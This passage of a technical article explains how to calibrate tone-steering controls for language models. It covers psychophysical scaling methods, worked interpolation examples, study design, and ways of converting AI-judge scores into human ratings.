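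Adding up many small steps avoids this problem, but Maloney and Knoblauch (2020) point out in *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance* that such a scale depends only on how often people confuse close neighbours. Evidence that it predicts how large a big difference looks is mixed.

### Comparing two gaps

Difference scaling, which Maloney and Yang introduced in 2003, measures apparent intervals more directly. A reader sees two pairs of texts and says which pair differs more in tone. If ψ is the position of each text on the inner scale, the reader chooses the pair k and l over the pair i and j when

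|ψₖ − ψₗ| − |ψᵢ − ψⱼ| + ε > 0

Here ε is a random error. A program sets the lowest position to 0 and the highest to 1, then finds the other positions and the typical size of the error that make the reader's choices most probable. It usually assumes the errors are normally distributed, but Maloney and Yang found that assuming other distributions hardly changed the results.

The method can reveal curves that fit none of the simple laws. In an experiment that Maloney and Knoblauch describe, six people compared ten black surfaces that ranged from matte to very glossy. Apparent gloss rose quickly, levelled off and then rose again, and the curves had similar shapes across people. Earlier studies with other methods and simulated surfaces had not found the second rise.

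Another study used difference scaling to choose evenly spaced settings. The researchers scaled ten levels each of lightness and chroma (the strength of a colour), then picked four that should look equally far apart. When people later compared colours in pairs, the effect of each level on their choices rose in a straight line, so the spacing was also even in a different task. The same check would be a good test for a tone control.

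The method is slow with text. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and there are 990 ways to compare one pair with another. Researchers use only some of these comparisons. A typical set of 210 takes 5 to 15 minutes with simple images. If reading four answers and judging which pair differs more takes 40 seconds, 210 judgments take 2 hours and 20 minutes. A developer could divide the judgments among many readers, but the resulting curve would describe the group and might not fit any one person.

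Difference scaling also assumes that impressions vary along one dimension and rise with the stimulus, according to *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019). Steered text can break both assumptions. Steering toward honesty may also make answers harsher, and the intended tone may weaken at high coefficients, as joy did in the study by Diallo and colleagues.

To detect failed assumptions, Knoblauch and Maloney propose in *MLDS* that experimenters check whether the judgments are consistent with one another. For example, suppose the gap between texts 1 and 2 looks smaller than the gap between 4 and 5, and the gap between 2 and 3 looks smaller than the gap between 5 and 6. The gap between 1 and 3 should then look smaller than the gap between 4 and 6. Frequent violations would mean that no single scale describes the judgments.

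The question also needs careful wording. Shi and Eskew (2023) report in *Criterion effects in maximum likelihood difference scaling* that choosing the more similar of two pairs is not always the opposite of choosing the more different one.

All four texts in a trial would normally answer the same question, so each question gets its own scale from 0 to 1. The same distance on the scale might therefore represent a larger difference in tone for a question about a dented car than for one about a late library book. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) extends the method to place different sets of images on a common scale. For text, this would mean asking readers whether two answers about the car differ more than two answers about the book.

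### Bisection and verbal levels

Bisection needs fewer judgments. Readers see the texts at both ends of the control and pick the text that seems midway between them in tone. They then do the same for each half, which gives five levels. An experimenter can check the result by asking for the midpoint between the second and fourth levels, which should be the third. But readers may take "midway" to mean equal ratios, as with Plateau's grey disks, so the experimenter should ask for the text that is "equally different from both".

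For verbal levels, readers label each text, for example as "not at all", "slightly" or "strongly" supportive of honesty. Ordinal regression then estimates where each label gives way to the next, without assuming that the labels are evenly spaced. In its common form, the probability that a reader gives label k or a weaker one is

P(label ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(tₖ − s)])

where s is the position of the text and tₖ is the boundary above label k. Suppose "slightly" runs from 1 to 3. A text in the middle, at 2, gets that label from only 46% of readers, and each of the other labels from 27%. If "slightly" ran from 0 to 4, the figure would be 76%. A developer should merge two levels if no coefficient makes most readers choose the intended label.

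Researchers sometimes define the levels themselves instead. *SAC* (2025) scores personality traits in model output from 1 (weak) to 5 (highly pronounced) by averaging scores on five aspects such as frequency and depth. This makes the levels explicit, but it doesn't show that readers see the four steps between them as equal.

### An example with interpolation

A developer who already has average ratings can interpolate between them to choose settings. Suppose readers give these average ratings for support of honesty on a 7-point scale.

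| Coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rating | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The ratings span 3.7 points, so five equally spaced levels are 0.925 apart, at 1.0, 1.925, 2.85, 3.775 and 4.7. The second level is 91% of the way from 1.2 to 2.0, which are the ratings at coefficients of 0.05 and 0.10. Its coefficient is therefore the same fraction of the way between those two, at about 0.095. The same calculation gives the other settings.

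| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target rating | 1.0 | 1.925 | 2.85 | 3.775 | 4.7 |
| Coefficient | 0 | 0.095 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.25 |

Five evenly spaced coefficients would have given ratings of 1.0, 1.4, 2.7, 4.15 and 4.7. The two middle steps would have been about three times as large as the first.

This method assumes that one point means the same change in tone everywhere on the rating scale. If readers' ratings bunch together near the top, equal steps in rating are unequal steps in impression. For example, if the strength of the impression were the square of the rating, the three middle settings would move to about 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18. The ratings alone can't show which set of settings is right, but difference scaling or bisection can. The calculation also assumes that tone changes evenly between tested coefficients, so the developer should test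 the chosen settings on new readers.

The emotion ratings from Diallo and colleagues show how much the settings can differ within one model. Interpolating the average ratings gives these five levels between coefficients of 0 and 0.35.

| Emotion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust | 0 | 0.135 | 0.184 | 0.223 | 0.35 |
| Fear | 0 | 0.076 | 0.210 | 0.243 | 0.35 |

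Joy ratings fall after 0.30, so a target of 4.2 would match two coefficients. A joy control should therefore stop at 0.30 or below.

### Designing the study

The most common way to waste ratings is to collect too many for each text. If a study uses m texts per setting and n different readers rate each one, the standard error of the average rating at that setting is

√(T²/m + E²/(mn))

where T is the standard deviation between texts and E is the standard deviation between readers of the same text. Suppose T is 1 point and E is 1.5 points. With one text and 100 readers, the standard error is 1.01. With 20 texts and five readers for each, it is 0.27, although the number of ratings is the same.

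The texts should answer many questions, and the analysis should separate differences between questions, texts and readers. A mixed model does this by giving each question and each reader their own starting level and their own response to the coefficient. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses a mixed model, with separate variation for conversations, turns and topics, to study how steering changes language models' ratings of their own states. In a study of tone, if readers' response curves differ only in steepness, the same settings can look evenly spaced to all of them, but if the curves bend in different places, no single set of settings will.

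All readers should rate the same few benchmark texts, and the range of the other texts should vary between groups to reveal any effect of context.

The study also needs a check on fluency. Readers can rate clarity, and a program can measure how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this with cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the words (or parts of words) in the text, where p is the probability the unsteered model gave each one. Tone can raise cross-entropy as well as bad writing, since a fluent condemnation may be improbable under a model that usually gives mild advice.

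In the same paper, one method of steering toward compassion lengthened answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at high coefficients. An experimenter who ignored length might conclude that a higher coefficient had strengthened the tone when readers were responding to longer answers.

Finally, steering strength needs to be fitted separately for each value and model. To reach a sycophancy score of 40 out of 100, Jin and colleagues needed a strength of 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma. Further training of the steering component for Qwen lowered the strength needed for a score of 60 from 1.49 to 0.87. They also found that a strength that kept text coherent on one set of questions did not always do so on another.

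### Recent controls

The recent work closest to a calibrated text control mostly uses automatic judges. Jin and colleagues chose steering strengths by interpolating a judge's scores, much as in the example above. For sycophancy in Qwen, requests for scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions, so the steps were about 24, 19 and 24 points rather than 20.

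Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built sliders for preferences such as "funny" or "formal". Their program compares the log-probability of each possible next word with and without the preference in the prompt, and multiplies the difference by a number λ. The finished slider has seven positions, from λ = 0 to λ = 3.

To test the method, the researchers varied λ from −10 to 10, mapped that range onto levels 1 to 7 and had GPT-5-mini rate the results. The rating rose by an average of 0.61 points per level, compared with 0.32 when the prompt instead included a setting such as "formality: 2/7". A slope of 1 would mean that ratings rose by an average of one point per level, but the steps could still be unequal. If the seven test levels were evenly spaced, they were 3.33 apart in λ, so the finished slider's entire range fits between two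 of them. In that case, the test is little help in judging how evenly the slider's own positions change the tone. GPT-5-mini's agreement with three of the researchers was also only moderate (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

People can find such sliders useful even if the steps are uneven. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 12 people used either the new controls or ordinary prompts to reproduce target texts, each defined by four preferences. On average, they matched 3.61 of the four preferences with the controls and 3.31 with prompts. *DimSteer* (2026) also compared sliders with prompting in a study of 16 people that focused on effort, sense of control and preference. Neither comparison tested whether the steps looked equal.

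In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor so that equal movements of a slider produce equal visual change, as measured by a program that compares images. They then adjusted the settings with an automatic form of bisection, which repeatedly adds a setting at the estimated midpoint of the largest remaining gap.

Fifteen people chose which of two edits had changed an image more, and the program's distances correlated at 0.86 with the scale values from those choices. In a separate study, 25 people compared sliders and said which one spread the change more evenly. They chose the new slider about 83% of the time. Developers of text controls could ask readers which control spreads the change in a text more evenly.

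The experiments also show that renumbering a control does not always improve it. When the researchers applied their adjustment to an older slider whose edits sometimes partly reversed, a measure of reversals got 34% worse, because the new settings clustered where the image changed fastest. Renumbering is harder still for text, because the image editor calculates new settings for each image and instruction, while a text control would probably use the same settings for every question.

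### Converting a judge's scores into human ratings

*You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) reports that models fall well short of the emotional intensity that users request, even when requested and measured intensity are highly correlated. For example, a control that delivers exactly a third of each requested change has a perfect correlation but is far too weak. Similarly, a judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings but rise at a different rate.

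To convert a judge's scores, a developer has readers rate a set of texts, runs the judge on the same texts and fits a function between the two. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching the mean and standard deviation on a fixed set of examples:

converted score = μₕ + σₕ (j − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here j is the judge's score, μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and the subscripts h and j stand for humans and the judge. If the judge's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and human ratings average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a judge's score of 80 becomes 4. The conversion is linear, so it can't correct a judge whose scores bunch together at one end.

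Quantile matching can correct a curved relationship between a judge's scores and human ratings. It converts each percentile of the judge's scores to the same percentile of the human ratings. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found that a version of this method reproduced the distribution of human ratings best and ranked first overall across the models and datasets they tested. But a matching distribution doesn't show that the judge and readers agree about individual texts, because even random scores would have the right distribution after conversion.

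Isotonic regression finds the function that best fits the texts' paired scores and never decreases. In this invented example, each judge's score has the same number of texts.

| Judge's score | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers' mean rating | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Converted score | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The ratings dip between 50 and 70, so the method gives both scores the average of their ratings. Conversion can also narrow the range of scores, as it did in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026). Isotonic regression raised the scores of overly strict AI judges to match those of an expert panel, but the highest possible score remained 5.

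A conversion that works for one model can fail for another. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, test for this by collecting a few trusted labels for each new system and checking whether the average difference between labels and converted scores is close to zero. Their conversion worked for three new systems but greatly overrated a fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment supports the test but doesn't show that a converted score can replace human readers.

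For a steering control, the developer should run this test separately at each coefficient. Suppose the converted scores are half a point too low at weak settings and half a point too high at strong ones. These errors average to zero, but the control appears to change the tone by a full point more than readers perceive. Errors are most likely at strong settings, because the judge may give high scores to emphatic words in a text that readers can barely follow. No conversion can correct the scores if the judge gives its top score to several texts that readers can tell apart.

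Even a perfect conversion of the judge's scores to human ratings reproduces any distortion in those ratings. A developer who wants steps that readers perceive as equal should instead fit the scores to positions from difference scaling.
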